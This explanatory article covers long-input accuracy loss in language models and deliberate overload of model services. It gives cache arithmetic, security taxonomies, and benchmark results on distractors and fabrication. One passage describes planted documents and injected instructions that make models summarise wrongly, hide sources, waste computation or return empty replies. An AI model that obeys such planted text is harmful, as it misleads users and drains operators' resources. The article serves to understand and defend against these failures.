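# Long-context confusion and deliberate overload in language models: how they differ and how to test for each

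## What overload means for a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Companies run these models as services, with one set of machines answering many people at once. "Overload" can refer to two problems with such a service. In one, the input is so long that the model answers badly, even though the machines are working normally. This loss of answer quality as the input grows, with the task unchanged, is called length degradation, or more loosely "context rot". In the other, the machines have more work than they can handle, so answers come late or not at all, though the answers that do come may be fine. Both problems can arise by accident, or an attacker can cause them on purpose. Deliberate overload is an attempt to make the system fail by giving it more work, or more demanding work, than it can handle.

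People confuse the two partly because both can begin with the same thing, a long request. It helps to follow one through the machinery.

### One long request

Suppose a property manager pastes a 200-page lease into a chat service and asks who pays if the basement floods. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. Three English words make roughly four tokens, so a 100,000-word lease comes to about 130,000 tokens.

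The operator's standing instructions come before the lease in the model's input, which also includes earlier messages and any documents that a search tool has fetched. The input and the model's answer must fit together in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Windows now range from hundreds of thousands of tokens to millions, so the lease fits. With a smaller window, the service would have refused the request, or the application around the model would have dropped or condensed part of the text, perhaps without telling the user. A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly, and accuracy often starts to fall long before the window is full.

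Attention lets the model use one part of a text when processing another. For each token, the model computes a relevance score for every token up to that point. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one and blends information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. The model repeats this in many layers, each with several attention "heads" running in parallel. A flood exception on page 170 of the lease can affect the answer only if its tokens get a large enough share, and some 130,000 other tokens divide the rest.

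The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For *n* tokens, each head in each layer makes about *n*²/2 comparisons, which is half a million for a 1,000-token question and about 8.5 billion for the lease. The lease is 130 times as long as the question and requires about 17,000 times as many comparisons. The total computation grows less steeply, because the rest of the model's arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length and some designs skip many of the comparisons.

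The service handles the request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole input. It can process the tokens in parallel, which uses the hardware efficiently. The user sees no output until prefill ends, so the first visible sign of a long input is a longer wait for the first word.

Prefill leaves something behind in memory. For each token, every layer has computed a "key", the list of numbers that later tokens use for their comparisons, and a "value", the information they draw from it. Recomputing these for each new word would waste a great deal of work, so the server keeps them in the KV cache (short for key-value), which occupies memory on the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, for as long as the request lasts. For a standard design its size is easy to work out:

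bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes of memory for each token, about a third of a megabyte. A 1,000-token question takes up about a third of a gigabyte, and the lease about 43 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte accelerator.

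The model then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one, which joins the sequence and adds an entry to the cache. Each step also reads the whole cache, so each word of an answer about the lease takes more work to produce than a word of an answer to a short question. Decoding stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the answer as complete, or when the output reaches the operator's length limit.

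A server can count the input tokens when a request arrives, but because of that stopping rule, it cannot determine the output's length in advance. A twenty-word request can call for a very long answer, and a model that writes out its reasoning first may produce thousands of tokens for a user who sees two lines.

The example so far has assumed that the property manager has the machine to herself. In practice, the server runs many users' requests together in a batch, because each decoding step has to fetch the model's parameters from memory anyway, and one fetch can serve dozens of requests. New requests join as old ones finish. One user's long request can therefore slow down other users' requests, even if no one intends harm. A lease with 43 gigabytes of cache leaves room for fewer other requests, so some have to wait in a queue. Its prefill can delay the next word for everyone else in the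 batch, unless the server splits the prefill into pieces and fits them between other work. If memory runs out in the middle of an answer, the server may have to set one request aside and redo part of it later.

### Four cases

When a language model is overloaded, either its answers or the service running it can fail, and both kinds of failure can be deliberate or accidental.

| | Answers fail | Service fails |
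|---|---|---|
| No attacker | A model muddles the clauses of a long contract | A surge of ordinary traffic slows the service |
| Attacker | A planted document misleads the model | A denial-of-service attack slows or stops the service |

In the muddled contract example, the model finds the general repair clause near the front of the lease but misses the flood exception in a schedule at the back, so it tells the manager that the landlord pays. The reply is prompt and fluent, and nothing looks odd on the operator's monitoring screens.

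A traffic surge might hit a tax-help chatbot on the evening before a filing deadline. Thousands of people paste in their documents within a few hours, queues lengthen, and some requests time out. Users who wait may still get answers as good as they would have gotten at noon.

A denial-of-service attack can look the same to the user. The attacker wants to make the service slow or unavailable, and traditionally does this by flooding it with requests. An attacker targeting a language model can also choose requests that take a lot of computation, so that fewer are needed to do the same damage.

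An attacker can plant a document where a model will read it. For example, a seller might publish a web page, or put a file in a shared folder, that a model later fetches when a buyer asks it to compare products. Such a document is hostile text, meaning text that an attacker has chosen to make the model's answers worse or the model more expensive to run. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the weakness to the fact that models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text supplied as data can act as an instruction. They report demonstrations in which planted material led systems to summarise sources wrongly or hide some of them. The document need not contain instructions. A false statement in a company's knowledge base can also make a model's answers worse if the model retrieves it and treats it as true.

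Muddled answers and outages can both be accidental or deliberate. The usual shorthand treats muddled answers as a quality problem and outages as a security problem, which fits only two of the four cases, the contract and the denial-of-service attack. It doesn't fit the tax deadline, which causes an outage without an attacker, or the planted document, which is meant to spoil answers.

Accidental and deliberate problems also share causes. If accuracy falls as inputs grow, the product has a flaw that an attacker can exploit by making an input longer. If a service doesn't limit the size of a request, a lease submitted in good faith uses as much memory as one of the same length submitted as an attack. Website operators have long faced a similar problem, because an attack that only slows a site is hard to distinguish from heavy legitimate traffic.

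In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker aims to run up the victim's bill. This belongs in the right-hand column because the attacker is consuming the service's resources, but the service may stay up, respond at normal speed and give only correct answers. The victim may not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

### How OWASP, NIST and the EU divide the ground

Three bodies have written definitions that bear on these cases, and they cut the subject in different places.

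The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The tenth entry in its 2025 list, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being a run of the model to produce output. The consequences it lists are denial of service, economic loss, model theft and degraded service. An application can meet this definition without an attacker, for example if a customer's faulty script resends the same lease every few seconds, but all six of the entry's example scenarios involve one.

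Many of the remedies work whatever the motive. OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, caps on queued actions, and a design that keeps part of the service running under heavy load. All of these would help on the night of the tax deadline. OWASP's "unbounded consumption" category also covers attempts to copy a model by collecting its outputs. These attempts exploit the same missing limits but need not slow anything down, so an incident filed under this category does not always involve overload.

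The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals only with attacks. In NIST's scheme, making a model's answers worse without slowing it can count as an attack on availability, which matters for the table. An availability attack on a system that generates text disrupts other users' "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality". The discussion of planted text gives a failure to produce helpful outputs as an example of a model made unusable. Other examples are injected instructions that set the model a time-consuming task before it answers, forbid it to use a tool such as web search, or disturb the format of its output so that the user gets an empty reply.

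Vassilev and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their chapter on predictive systems, which classify or forecast instead of writing text. They count it as an availability attack when someone corrupts the training data so that the model gets worse on everything. In an early case, researchers showed that a spam filter trained on doctored emails could still run at full speed but flag so much legitimate mail that it was no longer worth using.

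NIST uses a separate category, integrity violation, for attacks that make the output serve the attacker's objective, such as making a shopping assistant recommend the attacker's product. Making the assistant useless to everyone would be an availability attack. Both belong in the left-hand column of the table because the answers fail in both cases. In work that follows NIST, the term "availability attack" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything slowed down.

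The taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it does not cover the muddled contract. It also leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity, so it does not cover an ordinary flood of network traffic, even when the target is an AI service. It does include attacks that increase delay and energy use, which it calls "energy-latency attacks", but it puts them in the chapter on predictive systems, although researchers have built them for language tasks as well as for vision.

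The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some of those that employers use in hiring, to protect them against both accidental failures and attacks. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities.

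In a high-risk system that handles leases, the muddled answer would fall under paragraph 4 and the planted document under paragraph 5. The service column is harder to place. A traffic surge looks like a fault in the system's surroundings, though the text does not mention such surges. The attacks listed in paragraph 5 are poisoned data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The list does not include exhaustion of computing resources, although the word "include" in the paragraph leaves it open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The wording above comes from the original Act, adopted in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, has since amended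 the Act.

### The 2026 ranking

OWASP (2026) moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of its list, released on August 3. Explanations for the rise differ slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to the resources and costs of tackling the problem. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, describes a change of emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry. It quotes the new entry's warning about "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker, who might write costly prompts, use someone else's login details or tamper with an automated process.

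That emphasis fits how language models are served. The lease and a 1,000-token question each count as one request, though the lease needs about 130 times as much cache, and the length of either answer can't be predicted from the request count. According to Invicti, the new entry therefore treats a limit on the number of requests as insufficient and recommends cost controls that count tokens, along with spending caps and automatic cut-offs for AI agents. The 2025 entry already listed denial of wallet as an example, but the new one gives it more prominence.

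The rise is weak evidence that such attacks have become more common, because three quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote of practitioners and only one quarter from incident data. Those data come from 7,714 records in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. Incident counts can also mislead. Prompt injection, first on the list, would have missed the top ten on those counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against it, so fewer clean cases reach the databases.

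The practitioners' vote and the incident record differed most on wrong answers. "Misinformation", OWASP's entry for false or misleading output that looks credible, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and moved from ninth place to seventh. The entry includes errors with no attacker behind them, so a security organisation ranks a quality problem among its ten chief risks, which is one more reason to distrust the line between quality and security. The entry does not separate errors caused by long inputs from other errors, so it cannot be used to measure how often input length causes them.

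Investigating an incident therefore requires evidence of what failed and whether someone meant it to fail. An operator can learn much about what failed by checking replies against known answers and recording waiting times, memory use and the tokens each request used. These measurements cannot establish intent, because the property manager's lease and an attacker's copy of it produce the same numbers. To judge intent, an investigator has to look at where the requests came from and what their text was apparently for, and may still be unsure.

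## Why accuracy falls as the input grows

The model in the lease example missed the flood exception even though it was in the input. Researchers have proposed several explanations for failures like this. The exception may get too small a share of attention among 130,000 tokens. It may sit in a part of the input that the model uses poorly, or the model may use a similar clause instead. Length itself may also impair reasoning, so that a model reasons worse about the right passage even when it can find it. Experimenters try to separate these causes by holding the task fixed and changing one feature of the input at a time.

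### Diluted attention

A model converts relevance scores into shares of attention by raising the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Take the simplest case, in which one token holds the needed fact and scores *d* points above all the others, which score the same as each other. Among *n* tokens, the relevant one gets the share

w = e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

If *d* is 10, e^d is about 22,000, so the relevant token weighs as much as 22,000 of the others. Its share of the total weight is 0.96 in an input of 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 tokens, and 0.02 at a million. The share falls because there are more of the other tokens, even though the relevant token still scores just as far above them.

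A model can keep its attention on the relevant token if the gap between that token's attention score and the others grows with the logarithm of the input length. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million requires a gap only about 7 points larger. Training on long texts can teach a model to widen the gap, and some designs multiply the scores by a factor that rises with input length.

The formula describes one attention head in one layer, and most of what it leaves out helps the model. A large model has thousands of heads, and if one of them gives the needed token a very high score, later layers can use that head's output. A small share of attention can also be enough, because contributions from unrelated filler may largely cancel out when the model adds them up. Models that write out their reasoning can copy the key clause into their output and work from the copy. In some designs, most layers attend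 only to nearby tokens or keep a running summary instead of comparing every pair, so *n* is no longer the length of the input. One omission makes the task look easier than it is, though. The toy case has a single relevant token among equally irrelevant ones, while a real lease has many clauses about repairs, water and payment that can compete with the relevant one for attention.

A model can also answer badly even when its attention layers contain a usable signal of which passage is relevant. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share no keywords with the sentences that answer them. For example, one question asks which character has been to Helsinki, but the input says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. The researchers cut the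 input into passages and, in each attention layer, compared the average key of each passage with the average query of the question. Without any training for this task, the comparison picked out the right passage more often than chance. Yet the model answered 1.0% of the questions correctly when given the whole input of 128,000 tokens.

Kinderman and colleagues then trained a small add-on to rank the passages and gave the unchanged model only the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy at the same length rose to 24.83%, which still left about three answers in four wrong. Including more passages raised accuracy at first, because the needed one was more likely to be among them, and then lowered it as the amount of irrelevant text grew. Selecting passages reduces dilution, removes distractors and shortens the input, so the gain doesn't show which of these changes helped.

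### Position in the input

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. This position effect became a popular explanation for failures on long inputs and led to the advice to put important material first or last.

Two years later, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiments, the testers hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long series of essays or research papers and asked a question that only this sentence answers. They kept the question and the needle fixed and varied the amount of text around them, using 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions for each combination. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, but unlike in the earlier study, the needle's position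 made no notable difference.

Both results can be right. The models are two years apart, and developers who knew of the weakness had time to train against it. Chroma also limits its finding to this one needle task, so the 2023 finding might still hold for questions that need several facts from different parts of the input. But Chroma's null result makes position a weak explanation when a recent model misses a single clause.

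Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages so that a model needs to read less. The company benefits if customers distrust long inputs, so its general conclusion deserves some caution. However, it published its code, and its null result on position does not help it sell its software.

### Distractors and indirect wording

Chroma's testers also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needed one without answering the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle gave the answer, which was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice, another gave the classmate's worst advice, and a third gave the best advice from a high school classmate. In the fourth, the narrator no longer thought a classmate's tip was the best.

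A single distractor sentence lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. The distractors reduced accuracy more as the input grew longer. Two of the four appeared in wrong answers more often than the others. Model families differed in whether they declined to answer or confidently gave a wrong answer.

The toy formula helps to explain why so few sentences can matter. If a distractor scores 9 and the needed token scores 10, the distractor weighs as much as 8,100 tokens of filler. Four such distractors in a 1,000-token input cut the needed token's share from 0.96 to 0.40. Filler alone would have the same effect only in an input of more than 30,000 tokens. The formula can't explain why distractors do more harm in longer inputs, because if the scores stay fixed, the needed token outweighs each distractor by the same ratio at any length. Something else must make the needed token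 harder to distinguish from the distractors, perhaps scores that become less precise over long distances.

In Chroma's tests, accuracy also fell faster with length when the needle was only loosely related to the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some closer to its wording than others, and measured the similarity with software that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. The models did well even on the loosely related needles when the input was short, so those question-needle pairs were not too hard in themselves.

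Dilution would produce this pattern. A looser match means a smaller score gap, and with *d* at 8 instead of 10, the needed token's share is still 0.75 at 1,000 tokens but only 0.03 at 100,000. The property manager has the same problem if she asks about a flooded basement and the wording in the schedule is "ingress of water below grade".

The text around the needle can also affect accuracy. In a haystack of essays, models found a needle more easily when its subject was unrelated to the essays, but in a haystack of research papers the subject made little difference. Chroma considers two topics too few to support a general rule. Still, a tester who changes the filler between a short input and a long one may mistake the filler's effect for an effect of length.

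### Length itself

Dilution, position and distractors all make it harder to find the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that can find the passage still does worse on a long input. They split short problems that models often solve into the evidence, which holds the facts, and the question. They then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler from Paul Graham's essays between the two. The evidence stayed in one block at the beginning, which *Lost in the Middle* had found to be an easy position. The tasks were grade-school maths, multiple-choice questions, short programming exercises, and adding up three variables from a list of 50.

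In a separate run, the researchers asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted only recitations without errors. At 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39%. The gap between recitation and accuracy was widest for Mistral on the sums, where it recited 99% of the problems but solved 2%, down from 68%. Recitation did get worse in some cases at the greatest length, but much of the loss in accuracy had occurred by 7,500 tokens, when recitation was still mostly intact.

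Du and colleagues then made the filler less and less distracting. They first replaced the essays with whitespace, which carries almost no information. Next they moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally they put the filler back between the evidence and the question and masked it. Masking blocks the model's attention to the filler, but the filler still takes up positions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no filler to 30,000 tokens of it.

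| Task and model | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Whitespace first, evidence beside question | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, Llama | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Sums, Mistral | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Maths, Llama | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Maths, Mistral | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
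| Multiple choice, Mistral | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |

Essays lowered accuracy more than whitespace in every row, so the content of the filler matters, but whitespace also lowered accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to find x3 from three short equations. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly gave x2 as 100, then wrote two lines later that it could not solve the problem without the value of x2.

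The masking result is evidence against dilution as a complete explanation. Dilution works through *n*, the number of tokens that compete for attention. With the filler masked, the same tokens compete as in the short version of the problem, so if dilution were the only cause, accuracy should not have changed. Instead it fell by 12 to 50 points in the table, and on the maths problems Llama lost more accuracy with masked filler than with visible whitespace.

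The masked input still differs from the short one because the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence. Models encode how far apart two tokens are, and that affects the scores. Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that attributes the problem to a bias from training, where some distances are much more common than others. A model that has rarely had to relate tokens 30,000 positions apart may do it badly even when the tokens between them are masked.

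Distance can't be the whole cause either, because accuracy also fell when the evidence was right beside the question. In that version, the whitespace could still compete for attention. Each experiment therefore removes only one of the two possible causes. A test that removed both would show little for these two models, because their attention depends on the distances between tokens and not on their absolute positions. With the filler masked and the evidence beside the question, the model would do nearly the same computation as for the short input. "Length alone" is therefore probably best understood as two effects that come with length, more tokens competing for attention and greater distances between the relevant ones.

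The model recited the evidence on request in separate runs, so it may still have failed to find that evidence when solving the problem. This explanation is somewhat plausible for the essay results, but much less so for the masked results, where the model had nothing else to look at.

It is less certain how far this applies to larger models. The researchers ran the whitespace test on three commercial models of the time, and most of the losses were smaller. GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems at 30,000 tokens and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 also kept a perfect score on the sums and gained 6 points on the maths problems. The Claude figures are unreliable because the rows for two different tasks are identical, which looks like a copying error. The researchers did not test recitation in the commercial models because the models sometimes refused to recite from long inputs. They also ran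 every experiment only once.

The paper also proposes a remedy called "retrieve then solve". The model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers the question from a new, short request containing only those passages and the question. At about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain came from the copying itself, because the method also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove. The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on RULER, an established long-input benchmark. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder of two question-answering tasks at 32,000 tokens, and did not change on the easier one at 128,000 tokens.

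Du and colleagues note that the method depends on accurate copying. On the small open models, copying failures made RULER results worse than those from asking directly. With the lease, the property manager could ask the model to copy every clause about water, repairs and insurance, and then ask her question with only those clauses attached. If the model leaves out the schedule in the first step, it cannot find the exception in the second. The manager can read the copied clauses herself, which is easier than checking 200 pages.

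### Scores in late 2026

Scores on MRCR, a common long-input test, have risen quickly. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, for example for poems on the same subject, and must then reproduce the reply to a specified request. The harder version has eight such requests, so the other seven replies act as distractors.

In March 2026, the survey *Long Context Benchmarks* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% on the eight-request version at a million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. For the same range, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and each is the best result at any level of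 reasoning effort, so users on faster settings may see lower scores.

Cheaper models can be much worse at handling long inputs than their other scores suggest. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model in July, with GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna won 7 of 10 comparisons on agentic and professional work at a fifth of the price per token, but it scored only 41.3% on the long-context test MRCR, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. A company that switches models to save money could therefore get worse answers on long documents even as most of its other test results improve.

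*Long Context Benchmarks* also shows that a model can look better than it is when its context window is too short for testing on longer inputs. GPT-5.2 had nearly perfect results on this kind of test, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The steep decline appeared only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens.

On GraphWalks, the model reads a long list of links and must follow them step by step from a starting point. According to Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On a different GraphWalks task, it scored 97.5 at a million. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, which makes the task itself harder, so the drop from 91.1 to 79.4 doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

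Models do far worse when they have to check every part of a long input. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of about 26,000 random words (128,000 tokens) and asked for the one run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 97 of 100 lists, GPT-5.4 in 62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43. With reasoning off, Opus 4.6 found it in 25 and GPT-5.4 in 2.

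The researchers then scattered eight distractors through each list, each a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. No model found the right run in more than 2% of the lists. When the researchers placed the same distractors close to the right run, Opus 4.6 scored 98%, GPT-5.4 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%. The dilution formula does not depend on order, so it cannot explain a difference this large. Jain and Velingker suspect that the cluster stands out, so the model can find that region first and then examine it closely.

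Accuracy fell much less when the word lists came from real documents. Scattered distractors lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 scored 36% with them. The near-zero scores therefore depend partly on the random words, and a lease would probably not cause such an extreme drop.

Two other changes made the search harder without adding tokens. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97% to 23% when the question asked for the longest run in alphabetical order, which required keeping track of the longest one so far. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10% when the words were shorter, so that 60,000 of them fit into the same 128,000 tokens. The number of items to check can therefore matter as much as the number of tokens.

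Most failures in the study happened because models reached the output limit, which was normally 16,000 tokens including reasoning. GPT-5.4's score on the plain task rose from 62% to 92% when the limit was raised to 128,000. But when the researchers retried five of Opus 4.6's failures with a limit of 64,000, the model either ran out again or wrote more than 50,000 tokens and then refused to answer. In open models, whose reasoning is visible, the traces sometimes reached the right place and then kept repeating the same line, or copied out long stretches of the list. A short program would solve any of these problems immediately, so a model that can run code does not have to work through them in text.

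The table sets some of these results side by side.

| Task | Model | Input tokens | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce one of eight similar replies | GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Follow links through a large network | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 million | 79.4 | Agentpedia |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 128,000 | 97% | Jain and Velingker |
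| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 128,000 | 23% | Jain and Velingker |
| Find five words among scattered distractors | Claude Opus 4.6 | 128,000 | 1% | Jain and Velingker |
| Link a question to a sentence with no shared keywords | Nemotron-3-Nano | 128,000 | 1.0% | Kinderman and colleagues |

The bottom row comes from a small model, and the best commercial models may do far better. The three rows above it come from a model that several newer ones have replaced. Some of the near-zero scores may already be out of date, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) both date from November, four months after Jain and Velingker published their results. High MRCR scores alone would not show this. In the March survey, Opus 4.6 was far ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on MRCR at around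 a million tokens, but it found only one run in a hundred among scattered distractors in an input about an eighth as long.

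## What models write when the input is too long

When the input is too long, models mostly write fluent, ordinary-looking replies that omit a clause, get a fact wrong, or say that information is missing when it is in the input. Models differ widely in how often they state things that the input does not support. Nonsense, such as random words or one phrase repeated endlessly, is rarer on ordinary questions, though some tasks and settings produce it.

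What a model writes depends largely on whether the input exceeds the context window or the length of the texts that developers used in training. When the input is within both limits, the model receives the whole text but uses it badly. When the input exceeds the context window, software has to refuse the request or remove part of the text. If it removes text, the model may answer well about an incomplete document. When the input is longer than the training texts, the model's internal arithmetic can break down, and gibberish becomes much more likely.

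### Invented facts

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models invent facts about the documents in their input. Roig used templates to generate documents from a database of made-up entities and facts, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some trap questions asked about an entity that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to a question about a non-existent entity is a fabrication, meaning a statement presented as fact that the input contradicts or does not support.

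Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including 26 at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. He ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The comparison uses each model's best temperature at each length, so typical users would see somewhat worse results.

The median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy between the two lengths. The results table shows that accuracy fell in 25 models and rose in one, Llama 3.2 1B, from 24.8% to 28.6%. Roig acknowledges this exception in one place but writes in another that every model got worse. Roig attributes the rise to noise, which is plausible for a model that got about three quarters of the questions wrong at either length.

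Fabrication rates rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in 7. The table shows some of the range, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, 32,000 tokens | Accuracy, 128,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.5 | 72.0 | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 17.6 | 10.5 |
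| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 28.6 | 47.5 | 28.3 |

Rising fabrication seems to explain less of the lost accuracy than Roig claims. The median change in the fabrication rate was only about 2.7 points. Judging by how the published scores combine, trap questions make up roughly a third of the total, so the increase in Llama 3.1 405B's fabrication rate accounts for less than 2 of the 26 points it lost. Most of the new errors were on questions whose answers were in the documents. The lowest fabrication rate that any model achieved nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, from 1.19% to 3.19%. The abstract describes this as fabrication nearly tripling, but the median rate rose only from about 28% to 31%.

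The choice of model mattered far more than this. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both correctly extracted a fact from a single document about nine times in ten. But at their best settings, Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions and GLM 4.5 Air to 3.4%. If the property manager asks what her lease requires for a sprinkler system, and the lease never mentions one, a model that is good at finding clauses may still make up a clause.

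Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens, and two of them declined by very different amounts. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B's accuracy fell from 93.9% at 32,000 tokens to 82.7% at 200,000, where it fabricated answers to 11.2% of the traps. GLM 4.6 was almost as accurate at 32,000 tokens and still scored 85.8% at 128,000, but at 200,000 it scored 37.7% and fabricated answers to 71.6% of the traps. Even then, at the worst temperature, only 4.6% of its replies ran on until they hit the output limit. The rest ended normally, and a reader without the documents would have had little reason to doubt them.

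All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Roig tested no commercial ones. The best current systems may fabricate much less, so these rates are a poor guide to what their users should expect.

### Omissions and abstentions

In Roig's study, accuracy fell most on questions that need facts from several documents, which asked models to count, add up, compare or list things. Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B got 93.1% of them right at 32,000 tokens and 60.7% at 200,000. Over the same range, its accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 92.9% to 81.7%. A total or a list can be wrong because the model missed one item among many, and the reply does not show which item is missing. The test does not separate missed items from bad arithmetic, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers at 200,000 tokens (39% of the total) were incomplete.

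A model can also decline to answer. In Chroma's tests with distractors, Claude models had the lowest rates of false answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often.

Chroma saw the same caution with LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. It gave each model either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All models did much better on the short version, and the gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer on the long one.

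Abstaining is usually safer than inventing an answer, but an abstention can also contain a false statement. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. The answer was six, or seven if the last day counts. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not provide the dates, although it did. This reply is a fabrication by the definition above, because the input contradicts it. If a model wrongly tells a property manager that her lease has no rule on flooding, she may act on that just as she would on an invented rule.

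### Random words and refusals

The strangest outputs in Chroma's tests came from a copying task. The testers gave each model a text of one word repeated many times, with a slightly different word somewhere in it, such as a single "apples" among hundreds of "apple", and told it to copy the text exactly. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. A correct output was as long as the text, whereas the answers in Chroma's other tests stayed short.

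Every model copied less accurately as the text grew. Many errors were miscounts, in which the model stopped too soon or kept writing the repeated word until it reached the output limit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words when the text had between 50 and 250 words, came close at 500, and wrote too few beyond that. Models also placed the one different word correctly more often when it came near the beginning. Chroma had found no effect of position in its needle test, so position can affect how well models copy a sequence even when a test of finding a sentence shows no effect.

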